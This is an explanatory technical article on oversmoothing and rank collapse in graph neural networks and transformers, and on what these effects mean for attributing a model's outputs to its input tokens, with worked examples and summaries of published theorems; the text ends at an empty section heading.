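# Rank collapse, oversmoothing and the limits of tracing a model's decisions to its inputs

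## How layers mix tokens, and what it means to trace an output to its inputs

Oversmoothing is the tendency of the vectors inside a neural network to become more alike as the network gains layers. Researchers first described it in graph neural networks, which process data with links between items, such as molecules and citation records. A similar effect exists in transformers, the architecture behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other current language models. Rank collapse is the extreme form, in which the network ends up with the same vector for every word of its input. Both effects come from layers that mix information between positions. Input attribution, a common way of explaining such models, scores each piece of the input by how much it contributed to an output. If every layer blends the pieces together, it is unclear whether a score for one of them still means much.

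### Inside a transformer layer

A neural network calculates its output in steps, called layers. Training sets the constants in this calculation by adjusting them little by little until the outputs fit a large set of examples. In a language model, the input is text and the output is a probability for every possible next token. Tokens are words or pieces of words; in other transformers, a token may be a patch of an image or a column of a table. The model replaces each token with its embedding, a vector (list of numbers) stored in a table that has one row for each token in the vocabulary. After this replacement, the model handles only vectors, one for each position in the text. The vector at a position in a given layer is called the representation there. The model also encodes word order, for instance by adding a vector for each position to the embedding there.

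Attention is the part of the layer that mixes tokens. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the calculation. The model computes a query, key and value vector from the representation at each position. The score of position $j$ for position $i$ is the dot product of $i$'s query and $j$'s key, divided by a constant. The softmax function then raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so the resulting weights are positive and sum to one. For example, scores of 2, 0.75 and 0.05 become weights of about 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Position $i$ receives the average of the value vectors under these weights. The table of weights is called the attention matrix and has one row for each receiving position. A layer usually runs several of these calculations, called heads, in parallel and adds up their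 results. In models that write text, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, but in BERT, an older model for analysing text, it can draw on all positions.

After attention, a small network called the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) lengthens the vector at each position, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and shrinks the vector back. The same MLP runs on each position separately, so information moves between positions only in the attention step. *Attention is not all you need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021) describes this separation using matrices. If the representations are the rows of a matrix $X$, an attention head with fixed weights computes $AXW$, where $A$ mixes the rows and $W$ changes each row separately in the same way.

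Neither part replaces the representation. Each adds its result to what was there before, and this path around the part is the residual connection. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write out the sum for layer $\ell$:

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left( \text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k \right)$$

Here $h_0$ holds the embeddings, and the running sum at a position is its residual stream. The original token's embedding remains a term in that sum at every later layer, but later terms can outweigh or cancel it.

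Normalization keeps the numbers in a steady range. The usual version, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. A variant called RMSNorm, which Llama 2 uses, only rescales. Current models normalize before each part of the layer. Normalization acts on each vector separately, so it doesn't mix information between positions. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities.

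### Graph networks as averaging among neighbours

A graph is a set of nodes with links between some of them, such as atoms and their bonds. A graph neural network holds one vector per node. To update a node's vector, a layer computes a message from each neighbour, combines the messages by a sum, mean or maximum, and feeds the result and the node's old vector into a small network to produce the new vector (Joshi, 2025, *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks*). After $L$ layers, a node's vector depends on every node within $L$ links.

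This update becomes the transformer's when every node is a neighbour of every other and attention supplies the weights. Joshi therefore treats a transformer as a graph network on a fully connected graph of tokens. Results about graph networks may help us understand transformers, but the two differ in ways that matter. A transformer can connect any two tokens in one layer, while a graph network may need many layers to connect two nodes. Also, in the widely used graph convolutional network, the links alone determine the averaging weights, whereas attention weights depend on the text and change from layer to layer. A theorem about averaging repeatedly with one fixed matrix therefore does not automatically apply to transformers.

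### Rank and influence

The rank of a matrix is the size of the largest set of its rows in which no row is a weighted sum of the others. A matrix with rows (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6) has rank one because every row is a multiple of (1, 2). Rank collapse in the strict sense goes further and makes all the rows identical. Dong and colleagues proved that stacks of attention layers without residual connections or MLPs tend towards this state. For graphs, *A Survey on Oversmoothing in Graph Neural Networks* (Rusch, Bronstein and Mishra, 2023) defines oversmoothing as happening when a suitable measure of the differences between nodes shrinks exponentially with the number of layers, which excludes slower convergence.

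Rank only compares positions with one another, so tracing their contents back to the inputs requires the Jacobian. When one input number changes slightly, the ratio of the resulting change in an output number to the change in the input approaches a partial derivative as the changes shrink. The Jacobian is the table of all these derivatives. The derivatives of the representation at position $i$ in a later layer with respect to the embedding of token $j$ form a square block, and the overall size of that block measures the influence of $j$ on $i$. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) divides this size by the total over all input tokens, which gives shares that sum to one.

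### Three families of attribution

*Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) defines token attribution as one score per input position for a single prediction, with a sign if the method separates tokens that raised the prediction from tokens that lowered it. If a model classes the review "thin plot, but I loved it" as positive, we would expect the explanation to be a high score for "loved".

The methods that need the least computation reuse the attention weights, which the model produces on every run. A single layer's weights connect its positions only to the representations directly below, and by the tenth layer those representations already mix information from several tokens. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, therefore combined the weights of successive layers into one matrix, a method called attention rollout. Attention weights don't reflect the size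 of the vectors they multiply, so a weight of 0.7 on a vector near zero contributes almost nothing to the output. Some later methods in this family measure the length of the weighted vector instead.

Other methods work backwards from the output. The gradient, which is the Jacobian of a single output number, gives the sensitivity of that number to each embedding. Multiplying the gradient by a token's embedding estimates that token's contribution. The gradient can be close to zero where the function has levelled off, even if the token was decisive in bringing it there. Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a neutral baseline, such as all zeros, to the real input. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output score and divides it among the parts of each layer, layer by layer, under rules that keep the total constant. AttnLRP, a recent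 version, has special rules for the softmax and for the product of attention weights and values.

Another method is to remove a token and run the model again. If the probability of the predicted word falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the token scores 0.6. LIME and SHAP, two popular methods, do this for many combinations of tokens. LIME fits a simple model to the results, and SHAP divides the credit among the tokens using a rule from game theory. Both require many runs. A sentence with missing tokens is also unlike the text the model was trained on, so the model's response to it may reveal little about how the model handles the full sentence.

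The scores can look convincing and still be wrong, whichever method produces them. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) separates plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. Researchers usually test faithfulness by removing tokens. Removing the highest-scoring tokens should change the output a lot, and keeping only those tokens should change it little. These tests can also mislead. In one gentler variant, each token stays in the text with a probability equal to its score. Huang and Chan (2026) noticed in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that a method with generally higher scores can then do better on the test just because it keeps more of the text. They correct for this by rescaling the scores so that every method keeps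 the same expected share of tokens.

Barez and colleagues add that different attribution methods can explain the same prediction in substantially different ways, and that some methods are insensitive to the model's parameters. They accept attribution for triage and debugging but consider it insufficient for explaining the model's internal computation.

### Why mixing looks like a problem

An attribution refers to a token, but deep in the network, the representation at that token's position blends many tokens. Brunner and colleagues point out that a picture of attention between two words in a late layer shows attention between "mixtures of multiple words".

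In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) restate the objection for current practice. They report that the "token continuity assumption", the belief that the vector at position $i$ in a deep layer still corresponds to the word that entered there, fails. By the middle layers, the vectors had lost much of their alignment with the original embeddings. Attention maps still looked linguistically sensible after the researchers shuffled embeddings or swapped positions, which is a good reason not to trust a map because it looks sensible. The loss of alignment is weaker evidence against the assumption than it seems, because they give no figures for it and an MLP that turned every vector by ninety degrees, without mixing any tokens, would destroy the alignment just as thoroughly.

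*LIG* (2026) measures the mixing more directly, because it applies integrated gradients to one layer at a time to find what each position draws from the others. In its example sentence, each token in the lowest layer draws mostly on itself and its neighbours. Around layer 4, the phrase "The firm's drop in net" draws increasingly on the distant "a decline of 19%". In layers 9 to 11, the contributions become more uniform across the sentence. This is the pattern the objection relies on, though it comes from only one sentence.

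The objection applies most strongly to reading a deep layer's attention map as if its rows and columns were words. Gradient and removal methods do not assume this. They relate the output to the input embeddings and account for the mixing in between, gradient methods through the chain rule and removal methods by rerunning the model. Mixing could still make their scores correct but uninformative, either because the scores are nearly even across tokens or because they are nearly the same for every output.

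### Three questions and a small matrix

"The tokens have mixed" can thus mean that the positions have become alike, that influence on each position has spread over many inputs, or that nobody could work out the input from the representations any more. These are separate questions, and three tokens are enough to show it. Take a single layer that has no residual connection and no MLP, leaves the value vectors as they are, and uses fixed attention weights:

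$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.2 & 0.1 \\ 0.7 & 0.2 & 0.1 \\ 0.7 & 0.2 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose three tokens have input vectors $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, and every row of the mixing matrix is $(0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$. A model that generates text could not have this matrix, because its first position can draw only on itself. Every position receives $0.7x_1 + 0.2x_2 + 0.1x_3$, so the three outputs are identical and collapse is complete after one layer. A small change in $x_1$ still moves each output by 0.7 of that change, while a change in $x_3$ moves it by only 0.1. An attribution that assigns 70% of each output's weight to the first token is therefore correct. More averaging would not change this figure, because the average of three equal vectors is that same vector.

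The outputs no longer differ by position. Nothing in the third output identifies it as the third, and its explanation is the same as that of the first. This may be harmless for a model that classifies a whole text from one position, but it would make a model that has to label each word separately useless.

The reverse case, in which distinct representations have the same explanation, is just as easy to build. Adding a fixed vector that depends only on position to each output makes the outputs differ but leaves the influence of every input unchanged.

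The input can sometimes be recovered from the output even after collapse. Suppose each of three tokens is either 0 or 1, and the weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The eight possible inputs give 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1, all different, so a single output number identifies the whole input. With equal weights of one third, the same inputs give only four values, which show how many tokens are 1 but not which ones. If the tokens could be any numbers, the input could not be recovered with either set of weights.

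Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that in standard text-generating transformers, which have finite vocabularies, different prompts almost surely lead to different final vectors. Finding the one prompt that matches a vector may still take a lot of computation, a distinction that *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) draws explicitly. The proof also doesn't establish how influence is spread across tokens. In BERT, Brunner and colleagues found that a token's share of influence on its own position shrank with depth, though a simple learned map could still identify most tokens.

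The same matrix also shows that attribution methods can disagree even within one layer. If the inputs are 1, 10 and 10, the output is 3.7. Attention weight attributes 70% of it to the first token, while gradient times input attributes 0.7 out of 3.7, or 19%. Deleting the token makes softmax spread its weight over the other two in proportion to their existing weights, which raises the output to 10 and suggests that the token had been holding the output down. Setting it to zero with the weights frozen lowers the output to 3. Huang and Chan run their faithfulness tests both ways, once with the attention weights from the original text and once with weights recomputed after the change.

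## Theorems on graph networks: how repeated averaging spreads influence

In a graph convolutional network (GCN), the averaging weights depend only on the links, so one can calculate what many layers of averaging do. Each layer computes $\sigma(PXW)$, where the rows of $X$ are the nodes' vectors, $P$ averages each node with its neighbours and is the same in every layer, $W$ holds the trained weights, and $\sigma$ is usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

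### Why some averaging helps

Li, Han and Wu (2018), in *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning*, came across oversmoothing while trying to explain why GCNs work so well. One of their tests used Cora, a collection of 2,708 research papers linked by citations. The network is given the subject of 20 papers per class and predicts the rest. Adding the averaging matrix raised accuracy from 53% to 71% in a one-layer network and from 56% to 80% in a two-layer network. Papers mostly cite papers on their own subject, so averaging pulls each subject's vectors together and makes the subjects easier to separate.

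Further averaging also starts to pull different subjects together. Li and colleagues ran untrained GCNs with one to five layers on the social network of a karate club with 34 members in two factions. The factions were fairly well separated after two layers but mixed from the third layer on.

They also proved what the node vectors converge to. In a connected graph where every node counts as its own neighbour, repeated plain averaging makes all nodes converge to the same vector. In the usual GCN, $P$ instead divides by the square roots of both nodes' degrees (their numbers of links), so each node converges to a common vector multiplied by the square root of its own degree. The limiting matrix of representations has rank one in both cases, but only plain averaging makes its rows equal.

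The proof uses the eigenvectors of $P$, which are the vectors that $P$ only scales, and their eigenvalues, which are the scaling factors. In a connected graph, one eigenvalue is 1 and all the others are smaller in absolute value. Each layer therefore shrinks every part of the features except the part along the eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.

### From a limit to a rate

The theorem of Li and colleagues leaves out the weights and the ReLU. Oono and Suzuki (2019), in *Graph Neural Networks Exponentially Lose Expressive Power for Node Classification*, put them back and obtained a rate:

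$$d(X^{(l)}) \le (s\lambda)^l \, d(X^{(0)})$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the features and the nearest fully smoothed state, $\lambda$ is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues other than 1, and $s$ is the largest factor by which any layer's weights can stretch a vector. ReLU never increases the distance. If $s\lambda$ is below 1, the distance shrinks exponentially, and in the limit the network can't distinguish two nodes that have the same degree and lie in the same connected part of the graph.

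With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $s = 1.5$, for example, the distance falls by at least a quarter per layer. With $s = 3$, the bound grows, so the theorem does not guarantee any decrease. If $s$ is below 1, all features shrink to zero, and so does the distance. A later dispute centred on this case.

The value of $\lambda$ depends on the graph. Oono and Suzuki showed that in large random graphs, denser links mean the loss still occurs with larger weights. If every node links to every other with equal weight, $\lambda$ is zero and a single layer is enough to cause the loss.

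To follow such a decline in an actual network, researchers need a number that they can compute at each layer. The most common choice is the Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared differences between linked nodes. For $v$ nodes, Rusch and colleagues write it as

$$\mathcal{E}(X) = \frac{1}{v} \sum_{i} \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_i} \lVert X_i - X_j \rVert^2$$

where $\mathcal{N}_i$ is the set of neighbours of node $i$. Take three nodes in a row with the values 1, 0 and −1. Each link counts twice, once from each end, so the energy is 4/3. If every node then takes the average of itself and its neighbours, the values become 0.5, 0 and −0.5, and the energy drops to 1/3. A second version of the energy first divides each node's vector by the square root of its degree plus one. That version is zero in the limit that the usual GCN approaches.

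Rusch and colleagues define oversmoothing as the exponential decay of a suitable measure of the node features. The measure must be zero exactly when all nodes have the same vector, and its value for the sum of two feature matrices must never exceed the sum of its values for each. The square root of the plain energy meets both conditions. Exponential decay means that the measure stays below $C_1 e^{-C_2 n}$ after $n$ layers, for some positive constants $C_1$ and $C_2$. When the researchers sent random features through three popular kinds of graph network, the energy reached zero to machine precision within 64 layers.

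### Influence as a random walk

Like rank, Dirichlet energy doesn't tell us which inputs a node depends on. Xu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Representation Learning on Graphs with Jumping Knowledge Networks*, took up that question. They defined the influence of node $y$ on node $x$ after $k$ layers as the sum of the absolute values of all entries in the Jacobian block:

$$I(x,y) = \sum_{a,b} \left| \frac{\partial h^{(k)}_{x,a}}{\partial h^{(0)}_{y,b}} \right|$$

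where $h^{(k)}_{x,a}$ is entry $a$ of the vector at $x$ after $k$ layers. These scores, divided by their total over all $y$, form the influence distribution of $x$. It is an input attribution for a node's representation.

They prove in Theorem 1 that, in a $k$-layer GCN with plain averaging, the expected influence distribution of $x$ is the distribution of a random walker's position after $k$ steps. The walker starts at $x$ and at every step chooses with equal probability among the current node and its neighbours.

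By the chain rule, the Jacobian is a sum over all sequences of $k$ steps in the graph along which a change at $y$ can reach $x$. Each sequence contributes three factors. The averaging gives one divided by the number of choices at each node on the way, the layers give a product of weights, and the ReLUs either let the signal through or block it. Xu and colleagues assume that every path through the network is open with the same probability $\rho$, so the ReLU factor is on average $\rho$ for every sequence. The weights are also the same for every sequence, because all nodes share them. Only the averaging factors differ, and their sum is exactly the probability that the walker gets from $x$ to $y$ in $k$ steps. Dividing by the total cancels the weights and $\rho$.

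The assumption about open paths is strong, since which ReLUs are open in a real network depends on the input. The proof also averages the Jacobian itself, so positive and negative entries can cancel, while the influence score is defined by taking absolute values first. Neither problem arises without ReLU, because the Jacobian block is then the product of the weight matrices multiplied by one number, the walker's probability, and the theorem holds exactly. For trained GCNs with ReLU, Xu and colleagues compared heat maps of influence with heat maps of random walks and found them close, but they give only examples and do not report an overall error.

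If the theorem holds, the influence distribution depends only on the links and the number of layers, so two citation networks with the same links but completely different papers would get the same attributions.

In a connected graph, the chance of finding the walker at a node also approaches a fixed value, proportional to the number of choices at that node, wherever the walker started. This happens fastest in expanders, graphs with no bottleneck between any two large parts. Xu and colleagues point out that a walk in an expander becomes almost uniform after a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the number of nodes. Going from a thousand nodes to a million therefore only doubles the number of layers needed for every node to influence every other about equally.

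Many real graphs have a dense core and thin, tree-like branches. In a social network from Google Plus, a walk that started in the core soon covered almost the whole graph, while one that started on a branch stayed local until it reached the core after five steps. The same number of layers can therefore be too many for one node and too few for another. Xu and colleagues built a network whose last step selects among the outputs of all layers, separately for each node. On Cora, its best accuracy was 89.6%, with six layers, compared with 88.2% for an ordinary GCN, with two. Bottlenecks in a graph also cause a separate problem called over-squashing, the loss of sensitivity to distant inputs.

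### Three nodes in a row

The path A–B–C, in which every node is also its own neighbour, is small enough to follow by hand. A averages itself and B, C averages B and itself, and B averages all three:

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 1/2 & 1/2 & 0 \\ 1/3 & 1/3 & 1/3 \\ 0 & 1/2 & 1/2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Without the ReLU, the rows of $P^k$ are the influence profiles after $k$ layers. After one layer, A's profile gives weight 1/2 to A, 1/2 to B and 0 to C, and C's profile is the mirror image. The difference between the two profiles is (1/2, 0, −1/2). Multiplying this difference by $P$ halves it, so after $k$ layers the weights on node A in the two profiles differ by $(1/2)^k$. After ten layers, this difference is about 0.001. A's profile is about (0.286, 0.429, 0.285) and C's is about (0.285, 0.429, 0.286).

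Both profiles are correct, and neither is uniform. B has the largest share because it has the most links. But the explanation of A's output is now practically the same as that of C's. In this network, the nodes become alike because their influence profiles do. If the weights also leave the features unchanged, the outputs of A and C differ by only $(1/2)^k$ times their original difference.

Xu and colleagues found that GCNs with residual connections behave roughly like lazy random walks, in which the walker has an extra chance of staying put at each step. If each layer averages the old vector with the newly mixed one, the difference between the profiles is multiplied by 3/4 per layer instead of 1/2. At ten layers it is $(3/4)^{10}$, or 0.056, which is more than fifty times as large as it would be without the residual connection. This residual connection therefore slows the loss, but the difference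 still tends to zero.

### When attention sets the weights

Graph attention networks without residual connections oversmooth, even though they compute the averaging weights from the nodes' vectors and so could in principle learn to ignore neighbours that blur a node. Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2023) proved this in *Demystifying Oversmoothing in Attention-Based Graph Neural Networks*, assuming a connected graph that has self-loops or is at least not bipartite, a continuous attention function, and weight matrices that keep the features from growing without limit.

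The features then stay within a fixed range, and so do the attention scores. Because the scores are bounded, softmax gives every link a weight of at least some minimum $\varepsilon$ in every layer. When $P$ is different in each layer, its eigenvalues no longer determine whether the rows converge, so Wu and colleagues used the theory of products of changing matrices. In a long product of averaging matrices that all give at least $\varepsilon$ to the same links, the rows become equal. If we hold the attention weights fixed, these rows are the influence profiles, and they converge as they did on the path. The full Jacobian has further terms, because a change in the input also changes the attention weights.

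Attention may slow the process down. Without activation functions, the rate that Wu and colleagues can guarantee for attention networks is never faster than the known rate for GCNs. This compares two upper bounds, so it doesn't prove that attention is slower, but their experiments also suggest that it is. They trained 128-layer networks of both kinds on six datasets, and the differences between nodes fell exponentially in both, but faster in the GCNs.

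### What residual connections and normalization change

The lazy walk describes a layer whose weights pass the features on unchanged. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Connections Provably Mitigate Oversmoothing in Graph Neural Networks*, allowed random weights, though without activation functions and with the same $P$ in every layer. They measured how far the nodes lie from their mean $\bar{x}$, relative to their overall size:

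$$\mu(x) = \frac{\sum_i \lVert x_i - \bar{x} \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert x_i \rVert^2}$$

Without residual connections, the square root of $\mu$ eventually shrinks by the factor $\lambda$ per layer, whatever the distribution of the weights. With residual connections, where each layer adds its result to the old features, the outcome depends on the weights. Suppose each node on the path has one feature and the layer computes $x + wPx$. The part of the feature that all nodes share is multiplied by $1 + w$, and the difference between A and C by $1 + w/2$. For $w = 1$ these factors are 2 and 1.5, so the difference shrinks relative to the shared part by a factor of 3/4 per layer, as in the lazy walk. For $w = -0.5$ they are 0.5 and 0.75, so the shared part shrinks faster than the difference and the nodes' features become less alike relative to their size.

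A residual connection can thus stop the collapse if the weights counteract the averaging. Chen and colleagues proved that a residual connection always slows the decay when the weights are independent Gaussian numbers and the eigenvalues of $P$ are real. For certain families of small weights distributed symmetrically around zero, the decay is slower than exponential, so it would no longer count as oversmoothing under Rusch and colleagues' definition. Chen and colleagues also cite an earlier theorem that multiplying each addition by about $1/T$ prevents oversmoothing in a ReLU network with $T$ layers and Gaussian weights. On the path, with ten layers and $w = 0.1$, 63% of the relative difference between A and C survives.

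Another design adds the original input features again at every layer, instead of the output of the layer before. Scholkemper, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Connections and Normalization Can Provably Prevent Oversmoothing in GNNs*, studied this initial residual connection in the form

$$X^{(t+1)} = (1-\alpha)\,P X^{(t)} W_1 + \alpha X^{(0)} W_2$$

An ordinary residual connection adds back features that earlier layers have already smoothed, while an initial residual connection adds the original features at every layer, which eventually balances the loss from smoothing. On the path with $\alpha = 0.1$ and weights that leave the features unchanged, each layer multiplies the difference between the profiles of A and C by 0.45 and then adds 0.1. The difference settles at 0.1/0.55, or about 0.18.

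| Layers | Plain averaging | Ordinary residual, half and half | 10% initial features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.056 | 0.18 |
| 50 | 0.000000000000001 | 0.0000006 | 0.18 |

*Difference between the shares that A and C assign to node A.*

At two layers the ordinary residual connection keeps more of the difference, and by ten it has fallen behind.

For linear networks with random weights, Scholkemper and colleagues proved that initial residual connections very probably keep the features a fixed distance away from collapse. They also showed that such a network can produce any combination of the inputs and the inputs averaged once, twice and so on, but nothing else. A plain deep GCN, by contrast, ends in a state they call "memoryless", whose shape depends only on the graph. The guarantee requires nodes to start with different features, because adding identical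 features again doesn't help.

Later work distinguishes the two designs. *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026) proves a lower bound on the energy for initial residual connections and notes that a generic residual connection may not have one. *Adaptive Initial Residual Connections for GNNs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2025) extends the guarantee to networks where the connection's strength varies by node. The measurements of Rusch and colleagues fit this distinction. On all three of their graphs, the energy still fell exponentially in a GCN with ordinary residual connections but stayed about constant in GCNII, which adds the initial features again.

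Batch normalization, which is common in graph networks, also prevents collapse. It subtracts each feature's mean over all nodes and rescales the result, so it combines information from different nodes, unlike the LayerNorm of transformers. Scholkemper and colleagues proved that the rescaling keeps the features of a linear network from collapsing to a single dimension. With $k$ features per node, the features approach the space spanned by the $k$ leading eigenvectors of the centred averaging matrix. But this space again depends only on the graph, and the computation remains memoryless in the limit.

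On the three-node path, with one feature and batch normalization after every layer, almost any input ends up as (0.71, 0, −0.71) or the same with the signs reversed. The three nodes have clearly different values, but the output depends only on whether A started above or below C, so a small change in an input almost never changes it. Measuring only the differences between nodes would not reveal this loss of information about the input.

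Subtracting the mean can also cause harm, because it changes the leading eigenvectors, as if the graph had different links. In practice, batch normalization still helps deep networks a great deal. In tests by Scholkemper and colleagues, it raised the accuracy of a 20-layer GCN on Cora from 46% to 84%. A GCN with batch normalization and a tuned depth reached 85%, so the extra layers brought no gain.

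### Smoothing or shrinking

Park, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *The Oversmoothing Fallacy*, argue that many of these studies mistook a different problem for oversmoothing. They note that, in theory, each node's vector in a GCN becomes proportional to the square root of the node's degree. The plain Dirichlet energy should therefore stay above zero in a graph with unequal degrees, but Rusch and colleagues saw it fall to zero. The theory and the observation can both be right if the common vector is itself zero, which means that the features have vanished.

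To find the cause, Park and colleagues tested the components of untrained 128-layer networks separately. The energy fell about as fast without the averaging step as with it, so an ordinary network that ignores the graph "oversmooths" too. With averaging alone, it fell much more slowly. They attribute the rapid fall to the starting weights. The common Glorot rule sets weights that keep vector lengths steady in a network without activation functions, but ReLU sets about half of the entries to zero, which halves the squared length in each layer. After 64 layers, only about $5 \times 10^{-20}$ of the original squared length is left. The energy fell much more slowly with He initialization, which uses larger weights to compensate. Park and colleagues report that the code published by Oono and Suzuki and the code published by Rusch and colleagues both use the Glorot rule.

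The objection is correct about the measurements. Shrinking every feature to a tenth of its size reduces the Dirichlet energy to a hundredth, but the differences between nodes stay the same relative to the size of the features. The objection also applies to some of the proofs. Wu and colleagues distinguish two cases: the matrix products tend to zero, or their rows become equal. For activation functions such as ReLU, their proof of an exponential rate requires an extra condition, which puts the network in the first case, where the features vanish.

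Averaging may still be harmful. Park and colleagues used measures that also depend on the size of the features, so their experiment shows which step shrinks the features but not which step makes them alike. Chen and colleagues divide by size, and the nodes in their linear networks still become alike at the rate $\lambda$. Averaging alone can look mild because $\lambda$ can be close to 1. In a graph with bottlenecks, $\lambda$ may be 0.99, and 28% of the difference then remains after 128 layers. On the three-node path, 0.1% remains after ten.

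Two further results rule out shrinking as the whole explanation. *Smoothness Errors in Dynamics Models and How to Avoid Them* (2026) restates a 2024 theorem by Kiani and colleagues about the Rayleigh quotient, which is the Dirichlet energy divided by the total squared size of the features. If the features are random and the weights rotate vectors without changing their length, one averaging step very probably lowers the quotient, by an amount that depends on how many triangles the graph contains. Rusch and colleagues also tracked a measure based on the angles between vectors, and it fell exponentially too. They consider it a poor measure because it ignores length and so can't distinguish a feature of 1 from a feature of 100, but ignoring length is an advantage here. Part of the fall may come from ReLU, since vectors without negative entries can't point in opposite directions.

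Training can reverse some of the smoothing. In *Revisiting Oversmoothing in Deep GCNs*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2020) trained a 32-layer GCN on the karate club. The nodes were nearly indistinguishable at first and gradually separated. They also proved that a network without activation functions can't learn to do this, which agrees with the result of Chen and colleagues that the weights don't affect the rate. Park and colleagues combined residual connections with batch normalization to train GCNs of up to 1,024 layers with stable accuracy, although shallow networks still did best on many datasets.

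In another of their experiments, they gave every node the same input features and trained GCNs on the usual labels. On all five datasets, the networks kept at least 91% of their original accuracy. Since the features were identical, the networks must have relied on the links to tell nodes apart. A deep graph network can therefore classify its nodes well even if nothing in its output traces back to differences between their inputs, so stable accuracy does not by itself show that those differences have survived.

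## Theorems on attention without residual connections

Attention weights, unlike the fixed weights of a graph convolutional network, come from comparing the tokens, so they change as the tokens become more alike. Dong and colleagues proved that this feedback makes tokens collapse much faster than fixed averaging does, provided the network has no residual connections and the tokens start close enough together.

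### Splitting the output into paths

The proof starts by taking the network apart. A layer with $H$ heads computes the sum of $A_h X W_h$ over its heads, where $A_h$ is the attention matrix of head $h$ and $W_h$ combines its value and output weights. Putting this sum into the next layer gives one term for every pair of heads. After $L$ layers, the output is

$$X^{(L)} = \sum_{h_1,\dots,h_L} \left(A^{L}_{h_L}\cdots A^{1}_{h_1}\right) X \left(W^{1}_{h_1}\cdots W^{L}_{h_L}\right)$$

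plus a vector that is the same at every position. Each term is a path, which takes one head in each layer. Two layers with two heads each have four paths, and twelve layers with twelve heads each have about nine trillion.

A product of averaging matrices is also an averaging matrix, so every path mixes the original tokens and then applies the same transformation to each mixture. The attention matrices in each layer depend on the combined output of all the heads below, so the paths are not separate networks. But if the rows of each path's output are identical, the rows of the summed output are identical too.

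### From similar tokens to similar attention

To measure how far a matrix is from collapse, Dong and colleagues subtract the same vector from all its rows, choosing the vector that leaves the smallest remainder. The distance $r$ is the size of this remainder. To calculate it, they add up the absolute values in each row and in each column, multiply the largest row sum by the largest column sum, and take the square root. For a network with one head per layer, they prove that

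$$r_L \le \left(\frac{4\beta}{\sqrt{d}}\right)^{\frac{3^L-1}{2}} r_0^{\,3^L}$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors and $\beta$ is an upper limit on the size of the weights in each layer. A single layer gives $r_1 \le (4\beta/\sqrt{d})\,r_0^3$, and repeating this step produces the exponents.

With $4\beta/\sqrt{d} = 0.5$ and a starting distance of 1, the bound is 0.5 after one layer, $0.5 \times 0.5^3 = 0.0625$ after two, and about 0.0001 after three. After four layers it is about $10^{-12}$, and 32-bit arithmetic would round away a difference that small when it is added to a shared vector of ordinary size. If averaging instead halved the distance in every layer, the distance would still be 0.0625 after four layers.

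The cube comes from how softmax treats the scores. Write each token as the shared vector plus a remainder of its own. The score of token $j$ for token $i$ then splits into four products. Two of them don't involve $j$'s remainder, so they shift all of $i$'s scores equally, which doesn't change the softmax output. The product of the shared vector and $j$'s remainder raises or lowers $j$'s score equally for every token $i$. Only the product of the two remainders makes one row of the attention matrix differ from another. If the remainders shrink to a tenth, this product shrinks to a hundredth. The row differences then act on remainders that are ten times smaller, so the outputs differ by only a thousandth as much.

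A simple example of this has two tokens with the single values 0.5 and −0.5, and weight matrices that leave the values unchanged. The first token's scores are 0.25 for itself and −0.25 for the other, so its attention weight on itself is 0.62. The same is true of the second token, and the outputs are about 0.12 and −0.12. In the next layer, each token's attention weight on itself is only 0.51, and the outputs are about 0.002 and −0.002, so attention is almost exactly even in every later layer.

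### Where the bound applies

The bound shrinks only if $(4\beta/\sqrt{d})\,r_0^2$ is below 1. With the same weights and a starting distance of 2 instead of 1, the bound rises to 4 after one layer and no longer guarantees that the tokens converge. Longer texts make the condition harder to meet, because the column sums grow with the number of tokens even if the tokens are no further apart. The proof also replaces $e^x$ with the upper bound $1 + 2x$, which is valid only up to about $x = 1.26$, so the differences between scores must be small. The theorem therefore covers only tokens that start out fairly similar, and shows that these become identical. If the query and key weights are large enough, each token can attend almost only to itself, in which case the tokens hardly mix.

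Using $H$ heads multiplies the constant by $H$. With 12 heads and $d = 64$, $\beta$ would have to be below 1/6 to guarantee collapse. MLPs multiply the constant again, by the most they can stretch a difference between two tokens. They can therefore push tokens apart again, but cannot separate tokens that are exactly equal, because every position goes through the same function. Dong and colleagues call their condition pessimistic because they saw collapse well outside it.

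The proof for graph attention networks requires every attention weight to exceed some minimum $\varepsilon$, though it does not require the tokens to be similar. *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout* (2026) objects that this minimum is tiny in real transformers. With $N$ tokens, the proof guarantees only that each layer multiplies the largest difference between two rows of the combined mixing matrix by at most $1 - N\varepsilon$. For 128 tokens and a smallest weight of 0.00001, the guaranteed reduction over twelve layers is only 1.5%.

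### Experiments with real architectures

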